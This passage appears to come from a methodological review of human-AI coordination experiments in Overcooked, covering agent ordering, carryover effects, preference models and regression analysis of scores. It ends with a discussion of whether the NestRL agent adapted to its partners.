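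Blocks let accommodation build up without interruption, so they suit claims about practised scores. They also put the agents far apart in the session. In the *CooT* study, people played with their first agent in positions 1 to 8 and their last in positions 25 to 32. In the six-episode example, A's average position is 2 and B's is 5. If practice adds one dish per episode, it raises this participant's average score with B three dishes above their average with A. Interleaving reduces the gap to one dish, and the order A B B A removes it if practice adds the same amount each time. Because these two orders leave less of the practice effect in each person's comparison, an uneven split of participants between orders biases the results less.

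Interleaving also has drawbacks. With 32 episodes, blocks of eight involve three changes of partner, while switching after every episode involves 31. If a habit learned with one agent hurts performance with the next, interleaving can let it affect nearly every episode, whereas a block gives the person time to drop it. People also have to remember how each partner behaves, and may stop trying to learn any of them.

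An agent's memory complicates interleaving further. In a simulated test, CooT took up to six episodes to recover its score after its partner's preferences suddenly changed. If a person's habits change while they play with other agents, CooT may still act on its memory of their old habits when they return to it.

Blocks also make it hard to tell whether the participant or the agent learned. One participant wrote that by the last round BC had worked out that the participant liked to put onions on the middle counter. BC's actions depend only on the current state of the kitchen, and it has no memory of earlier episodes, so any improvement came from the participant or from luck.

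Blocks are a particular problem for first-contact scores. With four agents and blocks of eight episodes, participants first meet the agents in episodes 1, 9, 17 and 25, so they are novices when they meet the first agent and experienced by the time they meet the last. A researcher who wants both first-contact and practised scores could have people play one episode with every agent, in an order set by a Williams square, and then a block with each. All the first contacts would then fall in the first four episodes, but the practised scores would come from people who had already played with the other agents.

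For two agents over four rounds, as in the *NestRL* study, Penn State lists the sequences ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the four sequences, each agent fills each round twice and follows itself as often as it follows the other. Only ABBA and BAAB separate one agent's rounds, so a researcher can also see whether separating them matters.

### The order of kitchens

The simplest solution is to have each person play in only one kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* did this by randomly assigning each participant to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. This prevents experience in one kitchen from affecting play in the other, but each kitchen gets only half the participants.

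Sarkar and colleagues had every participant play with all the agents in Cramped Room before moving to Coordination Ring. CoMeDi led the second-best agent by 0.44 dishes in Cramped Room and by 1.20 in Coordination Ring. The larger lead is consistent with the researchers' expectation that conventions would matter more in Coordination Ring, but people may also have got more out of CoMeDi as they gained experience. A fixed order of kitchens, which the COLE study also used, cannot separate these explanations. Starting half the participants in Coordination Ring could have separated them.

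In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, participants instead played Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages, in that order, with one partner before meeting the next. The effect of each layout is therefore hard to separate from that of growing familiarity with the partner. For people playing individually, IBTS beat the other agents significantly only in Pipeline, which was always the second game with a partner. The paper attributes such gains to the long chain of steps a team must complete in Pipeline before earning any points, but having already played one game with the partner may have contributed. In teams of two people and one agent, the significant differences came in Forced Coordination, the first game, so familiarity can't fully explain the results.

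With two kitchens and four agents, researchers can cross the two kitchen orders with the four Williams sequences to make eight schedules. Each person should get a different agent sequence in the second kitchen, so that the agent they met last in the first kitchen, when they were tired, is not last again.

### Breaks and changes of partner

Breaks should come between agents, at the same points for everyone. A break in the middle of a block gives one agent a rested partner for half its episodes. Questionnaires already provide a short pause after each agent, and a solo game at that point might help people drop habits they formed with the last agent. It would also show whether they were still improving.

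Researchers usually hide from participants which method trained an agent, as in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). They should still tell participants when the partner changes. Otherwise, participants will keep playing as they did with the previous agent and notice the change at different times, which adds carryover and noise. *CooT* distinguished the agents by colour and randomised the colours so that no method always had the same one.

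What participants are told about a change of partner also has to be true. Biswas and colleagues told participants that each of the four main rounds had a different AI partner, but people actually played two rounds with each of two agents. Participants may have discarded what they had learned about an agent when it was later presented as a new partner. If so, scores from the second round with each agent would underestimate what people can do with a partner they recognise.

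Instructions reused from older software can cause the same trouble. The instruction screen printed in *CooT* lists seven games with seven different agents in each of three layouts, while the consent form correctly describes four agents in one layout. Participants who believed the instruction screen would have expected a new partner after every game, and might have taken several episodes to start learning how their actual partner played.

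## Asking people to rate agents they met at different times

Most of these studies also ask participants what they thought of the agents. Order can affect their answers even when it has no effect on play, because a participant's idea of a good partner changes with each agent they meet.

### The first agent and the ones after it

Someone rating their first agent has no other agent to compare it with, so they have to rely on what they expect of an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared 12 teams that had a supposed AI teammate with ten that had an acknowledged human in the same role. The "AI" was a hidden person, a setup called Wizard of Oz. After the first session, teammates rated the supposed AI significantly lower than the human for helpfulness and leadership. By the third session, the gap had almost disappeared. The hidden player may have improved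 with practice, so expectations may not explain the whole change, but they could easily lead an Overcooked participant to mark down whichever agent comes first.

Participants can compare later agents with earlier ones. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people the same robot with two faces, a cute one with large eyes and a plain one. On average, they rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain face 2.8. Each person saw both faces, so part of this gap may have come from judging the second face against the first, which psychologists call a contrast effect. An average Overcooked agent could likewise get a lower rating after a very good agent than after a poor one.

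A good first partner may instead raise the ratings of everything that follows. In *Seeing eye to eye*, 31 people used a robot and a smart speaker, and those who started with the robot reported higher satisfaction with both (a median of 4.5 against 4). The paper's significance test is meant for paired ratings, but the two orders involved different people, so the p-value is hard to interpret. A shift like this would do less harm than contrast because it raises both of a person's ratings and, unlike contrast, doesn't change the difference between them.

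Researchers can measure such effects by varying only the first partner. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) used this design with 354 people. In their first session, a simulated AI model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Everyone then had the same second session, in which the model was right 60% of the time. An Overcooked study could start half the participants with a weak agent and half with a strong one, then ask them all to rate the same third agent.

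### Crediting the agent with the person's own learning

In *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), 26 people looked after iCub, a humanoid robot playing a toddler, in two 12-minute sessions. The robot adjusted its need for attention to suit the person in one session and kept its settings fixed in the other. Half the participants had the adaptive session first, and nobody was told that the robot would change.

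Twenty people preferred the second session, five liked both equally, one liked neither, and nobody preferred the first. Twelve people thought the robot was more interactive the second time, but six of them had just moved from the adaptive version to the fixed one, which was less interactive.

The paper attributes the preference to the extra time people had spent with the robot and to what they had learned about dealing with it. Six participants mentioned such learning, and the robot's records are consistent with it. The robot reached one of its limits, nearly always from lack of attention, an average of 1.79 times in first sessions and 1.04 times in second sessions. Participants were probably right that the second session went better, but some of them credited the robot for the improvement.

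People make similar mistakes about chatbots. The 22 participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) talked to a chatbot for about a month before the researchers showed them its instructions. Half of them then reconsidered moments when it had seemed to learn. One had believed that it "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but that version of the chatbot never went deeper with anyone. The chatbot did remember past conversations, so some of its adaptation was real. But a *CooT* participant thought a frozen Overcooked agent had worked out their habits, even though it had no memory between episodes.

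People may also favor the most recent agent because they forget the others. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins, a game in which two players collect coins and can do so at each other's expense. After 12 one-minute episodes with four agents, participants could describe 82% of their partners in one study and 77% in another. In a third study, where each person met only one agent, the figure was 94%, but that study was also much shorter. The figures do not show which partners people forgot, though the ones they met earliest seem most likely.

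### The Fictitious Co-Play study

Strouse and colleagues designed their 2021 study so that participants didn't have to remember a partner for long. They recruited 114 people online, who practised alone for one episode and then played 20 one-minute episodes, four on each of five kitchen layouts in random order. The researchers drew four different agents for each layout. After every second episode, participants said on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly, giving ten preferences each.

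The agents were trained with five methods: FCP, FCP without the early checkpoints, self-play, population play (PP), and behavioural cloning play (BCP). In PP, 32 agents learn by playing with one another, and in BCP, an agent trains with a model of human play.

FCP teams delivered significantly more dishes than any other team (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Participants also preferred FCP to every alternative, though the preference over BCP was barely significant (p = 0.047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, they sometimes preferred another agent.

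People preferred BCP to PP (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ reliably in deliveries. Their delivery counts were close, so the lack of a reliable difference was not just a result of too small a study. FCP led BCP by 7.8 standard errors and PP by 8.2, which puts BCP and PP only about 0.4 standard errors apart.

Strouse and colleagues' recordings suggest a reason for the preference. People stood still for much of each episode, and the PP agents had rarely trained with partners who did that, while BCP had trained with a model of people who did. Several participants complained about partners that got stuck until the participant moved. An agent that copes with a stationary partner could be more pleasant to cook with even if the team doesn't serve more soup.

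Asking people about two recent partners made memory less of a problem, but they had still met one more recently than the other. They had also had an extra minute to learn the kitchen before meeting the second partner. Random ordering should have put each method second about half the time. The analysis of preferences had no term for order, so it relied on this randomization to balance the effects of order.

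### Three ways to ask

A rating after each episode records the participant's opinion while it is fresh, and researchers can plot it by position and exposure, as they would a score. *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, for example, analysed ratings of a robot's facial expressions with terms for the type of expression and the order in which people saw it. But a 4 given to the first agent may not mean the same as a 4 given to the last. Some people also rate more generously than others, which adds noise if each person meets only one agent.

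When people choose between two recent partners, how generously they rate doesn't matter, because the same person judges both at the same moment. But the choice doesn't show whether both partners were good or both were bad. Covering every pair also takes many episodes. McKee and colleagues asked for a preference after every two episodes, so they needed 12 episodes to cover the six pairs that four agents make. Six agents make 15 pairs, which would take 30 episodes.

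A final ranking takes a single question and lets people consider all the agents they have met, but it depends most on memory. The votes for best partner in *CooT* have this weakness, as do the preferences for COLE at the end of its study. Researchers who use a ranking should check how often people put the agent they met last at the top. With four agents in balanced order and no order effect, that should happen about a quarter of the time.

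Asking people to choose between two recent partners seems the best way to compare agents, with a rating after each episode to show whether they liked either one. A study that gives each person only one agent can ask whether they want to play with it again. In McKee and colleagues' third study, 301 people played one episode and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Because each person had met only one agent, contrast with other agents in the study could not affect that choice.

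### A model with a term for being met second

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices between pairs into a strength u for each agent. Adding a term for order gives

log[P(B chosen) / P(A chosen)] = u_B − u_A + δx,

where x is 1 if the person met B second and −1 if they met B first. A positive δ means that people favour the later agent, and a negative one means that they favour the earlier.

Suppose A and B are equally good, but people choose the agent they met second 60% of the time, and 80 of 100 participants meet A first.

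| Order | People | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| B, then A | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 56 |

The totals suggest that people prefer B by 56% to 44%. With 100 participants, this difference could be due to chance, but with 400 and the same proportions it would be statistically significant, and the study would report a preference between two equal agents.

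The model uses each order separately. Among people who met A first, the log odds of choosing B are log(48/32) = 0.405. Among those who met B first, they are log(8/12) = −0.405. So

- u_B − u_A + δ = 0.405,
- u_B − u_A − δ = −0.405.

Adding the two equations gives u_B − u_A = 0, and subtracting them gives δ = 0.405. In this model, therefore, the agents do not differ, and order explains the whole 56%. A real preference would still show in the result. If 70% had chosen B when it came second and 50% when it came first, the same calculation would give B about 60% of choices with order removed.

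Even with the correction, 100 people split 80–20 between the two orders give an estimate only about as precise as 64 people split evenly. If all 100 met A first, no analysis could separate B's appeal from its position, because there would be one equation for two unknowns. The model also assumes that coming second helps both agents equally. If B gains more from following A than A gains from following B, half the difference between those gains stays in the estimate of u_B − u_A, just as unequal carryover does with scores.

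A fuller version of the model gives each agent its own strength and accounts for similarities among each person's choices. Answers on a five-point scale need an ordered version, which preserves how strong each preference was.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, included an order term in their analysis of 287 people's choices between agents. Each participant played a game of intercepting moving targets with two of five agents, in counterbalanced order, and chose the one they preferred. They did this once with few targets on the screen and once with many. In the models that used scores and other records of play, the advantage of coming first was zero with few targets and 0.23 with many. An advantage of 0.23 means that people would choose the first of two otherwise equal agents about 56% of the time, though the uncertainty interval just includes zero. When the model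 used questionnaire ratings instead, the advantage with many targets rose to 1.07, or about 75%. The ratings may themselves depend on order, so this larger figure is not a clean measure of the order effect.

The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict. The iCub participants favoured the second session, while Mayer and colleagues' participants, if anything, favoured the first agent. In *Which One?*, people watched one robot tell a story and then saw it talk with another robot, and they were no more likely to choose the one they had watched first (p = 0.972).

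Even if people chose the later partner 60% of the time, that would probably not explain why they preferred BCP to PP. With five methods and ten preferences per person, each pair of methods came up about once per participant, or roughly 114 times. If BCP had been second every time, a preference of that size would typically give a p-value of about 0.03, ten times the reported value. This is only a rough check because it treats the five-point answers as simple choices.

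### When ratings and scores disagree

Some disagreement between a team's score and a person's rating of the teamwork is normal. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played Hanabi with two bots, in random order. The correlation between score and rating was 0.35, and only 0.20 when the analysis left out a bot that moved at random. At 0.20, scores account for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

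A rating that contradicts the score deserves more trust if it holds in both orders and if recorded play shows something people could have been reacting to. The low rating of Mayer and colleagues' Ignorant agent meets both conditions. The agent went after the most valuable targets regardless of what the person was doing. With few targets on the screen, its teams scored highest, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. The order was counterbalanced, and the records show that the agent often took targets people were already chasing. The more an agent did this, the less likely people were to choose it. The score and the choices can both be right, because the agent's teams could do well even though people disliked playing with it.

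Siu and colleagues collected this kind of evidence during play by giving participants a button to press when a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed the bot playing a card, 43% were for cards the bot should have known were unplayable. An Overcooked researcher could add a similar button and check whether people press it after collisions or long waits.

Participants are the best judges of whether an agent was fun or annoying, but they are much worse at judging whether it adapted to them. An episode in which the agent learned to give way can feel the same as one in which the person learned to avoid the agent. Ratings of adaptiveness, including those in the *NestRL* study, therefore need support from records of what each player did.

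## Analysing scores when position and exposure matter

Even a planned schedule usually ends up a little unbalanced, because people drop out or the researchers assigned the orders at random. A regression model can adjust for this imbalance. Writing out the model also shows which effects the study can measure and which the researchers have to assume are zero.

### The model term by term

Let the score be the number of dishes a team serves in one episode. A fairly complete model is

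score = constant + agent + position + exposure + agent × exposure + previous agent + layout + person + training copy + noise.

Each term adds or subtracts some number of dishes.

The agent coefficient is the difference in scores between agents B and A when everything else in the model is equal. If the model includes an agent × exposure interaction and counts exposure from 0, the coefficient is the difference at first contact. Researchers often centre variables before fitting a model. If they centre exposure, the coefficient is the difference halfway through a block of episodes, which may have the opposite sign.

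The position coefficients describe how scores change over the session regardless of partner, so they combine the effects of practice and fatigue. Giving each position its own coefficient is safer than fitting a straight line, because gains from practice tend to slow and fatigue may set in late.

The exposure coefficients describe the average gain from having already played with the current agent, and agent × exposure describes how much more people gain with one agent than with another. Fitting a straight line across episodes can mislead here too. In the earlier invented example where the ranking reversed, B led by 2 dishes in the first episode and trailed by about 1 in the eighth. A straight line fitted to the eight differences puts B's first-episode lead at only 1.0 dish. Separate coefficients for each episode avoid this error.

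The previous-agent coefficients show whether people play better or worse just after one agent than just after another. They can't show the average size of carryover, because everyone past the first episode has had an earlier partner, so the position effect includes that average. They also rest on the assumption that an agent affects all its successors equally, though a habit of circling clockwise, for example, hurts only with a partner that circles the other way. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024) describes models that let carryover depend on both treatments, but these need many extra terms when there are several treatments, since even six agents make 30 ordered pairs.

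Layout coefficients account for differences in productivity between kitchens. If the best agent may depend on the kitchen, the model also needs an agent × layout interaction.

### People and training copies

The last two terms before the noise are random effects. The model treats participants as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary, instead of fitting a separate coefficient for each one. It does the same for the trained copies of each agent, which differ because each training run starts from a different random seed.

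*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a plan to use such a model in a study where a person and an agent land a simulated spacecraft together. The person fires the side thrusters and the agent fires the main engine. One hundred people will each play 20 episodes with each of four types of agent. The researchers will train ten copies of each type, and ten people will play with each copy. The model has a coefficient for agent type, random effects for person and copy, and a covariate for the trial's place in the session, because the order is random and not balanced. It averages each person's 20 episodes with an agent, so it has no exposure term and cannot show whether the ranking of agent types changes between the first episode and the twentieth.

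The random effect for copies matters because recruiting more people does not average out differences between training runs. Suppose the average scores of copies of the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 1 dish. If the study uses eight copies of each agent, the standard error of the difference between two agents cannot fall below √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 dishes, however many people play. With one copy of each, the minimum is 1.4 dishes, and researchers cannot tell a better training method from a luckier run.

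Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that ten copies give only a rough estimate of how much copies vary. They argue that this does not threaten the main comparison, since its standard error already reflects the variation. This seems a little optimistic, because if the estimated variation is zero, which is quite possible with so few copies, the confidence interval will be as narrow as if all the copies were identical.

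### What each schedule can estimate

No schedule estimates every term.

| Schedule | Position | Exposure | Agent × exposure | Previous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per person, several episodes | Only combined with exposure | Only combined with position | Yes | Does not arise |
| Two agents, one episode each, both orders | Yes | No | No | Only by comparing different people |
| Three or more agents, one episode each | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the orders are varied enough |
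| Several agents in blocks of episodes | Yes | Only with an extra assumption | Yes | Yes, with three or more agents |

When people play one episode with each agent, exposure is 0 in every row of the data, so no analysis can estimate its effect. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used this design, and its final scores can't show how much people adjusted to their partner during a game.

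When everyone changes partner at the same points, separating the effect of exposure from that of position requires an extra assumption. In *CooT*, everyone changed partner after episodes 8, 16 and 24, so a person in episode 11 always had an exposure of 2. If each of the 32 positions has its own coefficient, these coefficients already account for exposure completely. A researcher could assume that practice adds the same amount in every episode, or avoid the problem by giving different participants blocks of different lengths. The agent × exposure coefficients do not need the assumption about practice, because different people play with different agents at each position.

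### Four mean scores and three answers

In the simplest within-subject study, each participant completes one episode with each of two agents, and half the participants follow each order. Suppose the mean scores are as follows.

| Order | First episode | Second episode | Total | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 4 | B: 6 | 10 | 2 |
| B, then A | B: 6 | A: 6 | 12 | 0 |

These are the expected scores in the earlier example of unequal carryover. A starts at 4 dishes, B's true lead is 2, and practice adds 1. Playing with A first lowers B's score by 1 dish, and playing with B first raises A's by 1.

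Averaging the last column gives the balanced estimate, a lead of 1 dish for B. Comparing only the first episodes gives the true value, 6 − 4 = 2, because nobody has yet played with another agent. Each group played once with each agent and once in each position, so the agents and the practice effect contribute equally to both groups' totals. The difference between the totals, 10 − 12 = −2, is therefore the carryover gap, which is what playing with A first adds to B's score minus what playing with B first adds to A's.

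Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that gives all three results at once:

score = β₀ + β₁·B + β₂·second + β₃·B·second.

Here B is 1 for episodes with agent B and 0 for episodes with A, and "second" is 1 for second episodes. The four means give β₀ = 4, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = −2. The first-episode comparison is β₁, the balanced estimate is β₁ + β₃/2 = 1, and the carryover gap is β₃. If there is no carryover gap, the balanced estimate from this regression stays correct when the two groups differ in size. The standard errors must account for each person having two scores.

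Four means can determine only four numbers. Three of these are the constant, the agent effect and the position effect, as Koner explains, so β₃ combines all other effects. The same table would result if there were no carryover, but practice added 2 dishes to people's scores with A and nothing to their scores with B. B would then lead by 2 dishes with beginners and by none with people who had played once.

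In a real sample, a chance difference between the groups is a third possible explanation. Suppose the people who started with B happened to be better players by one dish per episode. If B's true lead is one dish, practice adds one dish and there is no carryover, the table would be exactly the same. The balanced estimate would then be right and the first-episode comparison wrong.

### Why the carryover test is weak

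A researcher can test whether the two totals differ by more than chance would explain. But a person's skill, which cancels when we subtract one of their scores from the other, counts twice when we add them. With the standard deviations used earlier, 3 dishes between people and 2 between episodes, a person's total has variance 4 × 9 + 2 × 4 = 44. If 32 people play in each order, the difference between the mean totals has variance

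44/32 + 44/32 = 2.75,

and a standard error of 1.66 dishes. The true gap of 2 dishes is only 1.2 standard errors, so the test has a power of about 23%. It would miss the gap in roughly three studies out of four.

Data from the same 64 people give a much more precise estimate of B's lead, but the estimate is centred on about 1 dish instead of the true 2. The balanced estimate has a standard error of 0.35 dishes, so if the means matched the table exactly, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 and exclude the true lead.

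The carryover test would need about 345 people to reach 80% power, whereas detecting a 2-dish difference between agents from first episodes alone takes only 102. Liu and Zhang prove that the carryover test has less power than the first-episode test whenever each person's two scores are positively correlated and the carryover gap is no larger than the treatment effect. A study large enough to rely on its carryover test could therefore have compared the agents without the second episodes.

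### Freeman's objection to testing first

For many years, statisticians analysed drug trials of this kind in two stages. They first tested for carryover, usually at the 10% level because the test was weak. If the result was not significant, they compared each patient's two scores; otherwise, they compared only the patients' first scores. Koner traces this to a 1965 paper by Grizzle. In 1989 Peter Freeman showed that the procedure produces too many false positives, even when there is no carryover.

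*Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with identical treatments and no carryover. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should show a significant treatment difference by chance. The difference was significant in 50 trials when treatments were compared within patients and in 53 when only first scores were compared, so either method used alone was close to the expected number. With the two-stage procedure, it was significant in 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first scores also differed significantly between treatments.

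The trouble comes from unlucky random assignment. Suppose agents A and B are identical, but the better players happen to start with B. Their totals are higher, so the researcher concludes that there is carryover, abandons the within-person comparison and compares only the first episodes. B then looks like the better agent because the better players were paired with it. Their skill would not have affected the within-person comparison.

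In Senn's simulation, the statistics for the carryover test and the first-score comparison had a correlation of 0.92. For the Overcooked example, the correlation between the difference in totals and the difference in first scores is 22/√(13 × 44), which is also 0.92. Using the two-stage procedure for Overcooked scores would therefore lead to much the same problem.

The two-stage procedure also produces unreliable confidence intervals. Using variances from a survey experiment with 453 people, Liu and Zhang calculated that the procedure's 95% interval would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time with no carryover gap, but as little as 43.3% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points on the survey's three-point scale. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) concludes that the procedure also performs poorly when each person has both treatments twice, even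 though researchers can then estimate carryover from differences within people.

### The advice that replaced it

In *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, Senn (2022) says that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Freeman preferred a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve. In a comment on Senn's 2020 post, Grieve says that his analysis has a major flaw, because it treats the size of the carryover as unrelated to the size of the treatment effect, when carryover is very unlikely to be larger than the treatment effect.

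*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), a current reporting guideline for crossover trials, advises against testing for carryover. Researchers should instead explain why they expect carryover to be negligible and base the analysis on differences within people. They should also say whether they decided in advance to adjust for position, and report each treatment's results in each period. For Overcooked, reporting those results means printing a table like the one with four mean scores, so that readers can work out all three answers.

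Analysing only the first episodes is legitimate if the researchers chose to do so before seeing the data. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024) make this point about systematic reviews in *Including variants on randomized trials*, but warn that the approach discards more than half the information and needs a good reason. Making a claim about people who have never played with another agent seems to me a good reason in principle, though the study must recruit enough people for the analysis.

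Liu and Zhang add a sensitivity analysis, which asks how much carryover would change the conclusion. The corrected lead is the balanced estimate minus half the carryover gap. With an estimate of 1 dish and a standard error of 0.35, B's lead stops being significant if the gap favours B by more than about

2 × (1 − 1.96 × 0.35) ≈ 0.6 dishes.

The researcher can then watch recorded games and judge whether a gap of that size is plausible. In this example it plainly is, since one blocked corridor can reduce a team's output by more than half a dish. In a reanalysis of eight published papers, the gap needed to remove significance averaged about 1.2 times the estimated effect, so those results were more robust than this one.

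### Errors that change the conclusion

Treating episodes as separate people makes a study look far more precise than it is. Suppose a between-subject study gives each agent 20 people, who play eight episodes each. The 160 scores per agent are not independent, because a good player tends to score well in all eight episodes. With the usual standard deviations, they carry about as much information as 27 scores from different people. A test that treats all 160 as independent would find a significant difference between two identical agents about 42% of the time, instead of 5%.

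The problem is worse when some people play far more than others. In the Hanabi data behind *The Convention Gap*, one of the 228 participants played 568 of the 2,040 games, so a plain average over games would have given that person more than a quarter of the weight. For its paired comparisons, the paper instead calculated a difference for each participant and weighted all participants equally.

A random effect for person is not enough in a within-subject study. It allows some people to be better players, but not for some people to do unusually well with agent B. Suppose B's advantage varies across people with a standard deviation of 2 dishes, and everyone plays eight episodes with each agent. A model with only a random effect for person would give a standard error for B's average advantage that is about half the correct size. Researchers can add a random effect for each combination of person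 and agent, or average each person's episodes with an agent before fitting the model, as Simmons and colleagues plan to do.

Averaging can also mislead when the ranking reverses. In the earlier example, a model without an agent × exposure term would estimate only B's mean lead over the eight episodes, −0.25 dishes. In a study of ordinary size, this difference would probably not be significant, and readers would conclude that the agents were about equal.

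A non-significant order test does not show that order has no effect. In the example with 32 people per order, the estimated carryover gap would be −2 dishes, with a 95% interval from about −5.3 to 1.3. That interval is compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice as large as B's true lead. Using real survey data, Liu and Zhang created a carryover gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had received the treatment first, and the test still failed to detect it. Researchers should report the estimate and its interval, not just the p-value.

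### The CECP study

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) shows how these choices affect a real comparison. The paper tests Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which first trains partners by self-play in many automatically generated kitchens, then trains one agent with those partners across the same range of kitchens. Training leaves out the five standard layouts, so the agent had never practised in the kitchens where people played with it. The human study compared CECP with FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and CEC, a self-play agent trained across many kitchens without a separate population of partners.

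The 73 participants each played one short episode with every agent, in random order and in one of two kitchens. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. Participants also rated CECP as more adaptive and less frustrating.

For the ratings, the researchers used a paired test, which compares each person's answers about two agents. For the scores, they used Welch's t-test, which compares two separate groups without assuming that their scores are equally spread out, even though the same 73 people played with every agent. With the standard deviations of the worked example, Welch's test would use a standard error of 0.60 dishes for the difference between two agents, while a paired analysis would give 0.33. Welch's test also treats the difference between the two kitchens as noise. Each person stayed in one kitchen, so pairing would remove that difference.

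Ignoring pairing usually makes confidence intervals too wide and real differences harder to find, so this mistake is unlikely to have produced CECP's significant leads. A paired analysis might have found differences among the other five agents that Welch's test missed.

Welch's test also ignores differences between training copies, which makes its standard error too small and offsets the other mistake. Eight copies of each method were in use, and about nine people played with each copy of CECP. If copies of a method differ with a standard deviation of 1 dish, the correct standard error for a comparison of methods is about 0.60 and Welch's test gives 0.62, so the two mistakes nearly cancel. If the standard deviation is 2 dishes, the correct standard error is about 1.05 and Welch's test gives 0.68. We would need the scores for each copy to know which case is closer to the truth. Those data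 already exist, so the analysis could include a term for copy. Drawing from eight copies was still much better than testing one.

The score analysis also has no term for position. Six agents have 720 possible orders, so 73 people could cover at most about a tenth of them. As in *CooT*, some agents will usually come early more often than others by chance. The difference between two agents' average positions has a standard deviation of about 0.31 places. If practice adds half a dish per episode, an imbalance of that size shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.15 dishes.

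A position term would remove most of this shift and add only five coefficients. Practice alone could create a one-dish lead only if the two agents' average positions differed by two places, which is more than six standard deviations. Position is therefore a poor explanation for a large lead by CECP, but it could matter in a close comparison.

Unequal carryover is also easier to study here than with two agents, because each agent came immediately before another one in about 61 episodes and the same people played after several different agents. With the usual standard deviations, the model could estimate the difference between playing just after one agent and just after another with a standard error of roughly 0.4 dishes, compared with 1.66 in the two-agent example. Comparing only first episodes would be less useful, since it would leave about 12 people per agent, spread over two kitchens.

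### A plan to register before collecting data

A repeat of the study could fix most of these problems with one fewer participant, because 72 people divide evenly among the six orders of a Williams square, the two kitchens and the eight copies. The researchers would need to decide in advance how many comparisons the new agent has to win. Simmons and colleagues require theirs to beat every rival, and note that this needs no correction for multiple tests, since one failure is enough to reject the claim. The registered plan could read:

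> Each of 72 people will play one episode with each of six agents, and the outcome is the number of dishes served in each episode. Six people will follow each Williams sequence in each of two layouts, and nine people will play with each of the eight copies of every agent. We will model dishes as agent + position + layout + agent × layout, with a separate coefficient for each position and random effects for person and training copy. The main result will be the new agent's lead over each rival, averaged equally over the two layouts, with 95% intervals. We will call it the best agent only if all five leads are significant at the 5% level. We will not use a carryover test to choose which scores to analyse. Instead, we will refit the model with the previous agent as an added term and report both sets of leads. We will also report each agent's mean score at each position and the comparison of first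 episodes alone, whatever they show. Before looking at any scores, we will use key-press records to exclude inactive players, and we will report the number excluded for each agent and position.

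## Separating what the agent does from what the person learns

Suppose scores with an agent rise over five episodes, and the analysis has ruled out the order of agents as the cause. The person may have learned to work with the agent, the agent may have adapted to the person, or both. Researchers who claim that their training method produces an adaptive agent need to know which, because only the part of the rise that comes from the agent's adaptation supports the claim.

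### What an agent's memory changes

If the agent is frozen and keeps no memory between episodes, it follows the same rules in its fifth episode as in its first. Apart from chance, any rise in the team's score comes from the person. The agent may still behave differently, because changes in what the person does put it in new situations. For example, if the person stops blocking a corridor, the agent may deliver twice as many dishes without having learned anything.

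A frozen agent that keeps a memory is harder to interpret. Let S(1) be the team's expected score in the first episode, a(k) what the agent's memory has added by episode k, and p(k) what the person's learning has added. The score is then

S(k) = S(1) + a(k) + p(k).

The curve shows only the sum of a(k) and p(k). A rise of 3 dishes could come from the agent's memory, human learning or any mixture of the two, and recruiting more people does not separate them. *CooT* cites participants' comments as evidence that people noticed the CooT agent adapting, but one participant said much the same about an agent with no memory.

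### The NestRL study

NestRL is an agent designed for partners who adapt. Biswas and colleagues trained it in stages, in their three-recipe version of Overcooked, where each cook can reach only half of the ingredients. They began with simple scripted cooks that each make one of the three salads. They then trained a set of partners with these cooks, and the partners learned to wait and see which salad the other cook was making. Finally, they trained NestRL with these partners. Because the partners waited, NestRL learned to lead. In simulated games, it committed to a salad before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and when it did, the partner's first ingredient fitted that salad 84% of the time.

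In the human study described earlier, people succeeded in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, the comparison agent. Success rose over the five episodes of a round only with NestRL. The researchers had expected NestRL to improve as it observed the person, and in the caption of their graph they attribute the rise to the robot adapting to its partner.

The flat PACE curve makes some other explanations less likely. PACE has the same kind of network and the same five-episode memory as NestRL, so a memory alone is not enough to make scores rise. General practice, such as getting faster at chopping vegetables, should have raised success with PACE too.

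The bonus weakens this second argument. Participants earned $0.625 for each round in which all five episodes succeeded, so after one failure they could earn no bonus until the next round. If every episode had the average chance of success, independently of the others, participants would have lost the bonus before the fifth episode in about 93% of PACE rounds, compared with 60% of NestRL rounds. If they stopped trying once the bonus was lost, that could have cancelled out any improvement from practice with PACE.

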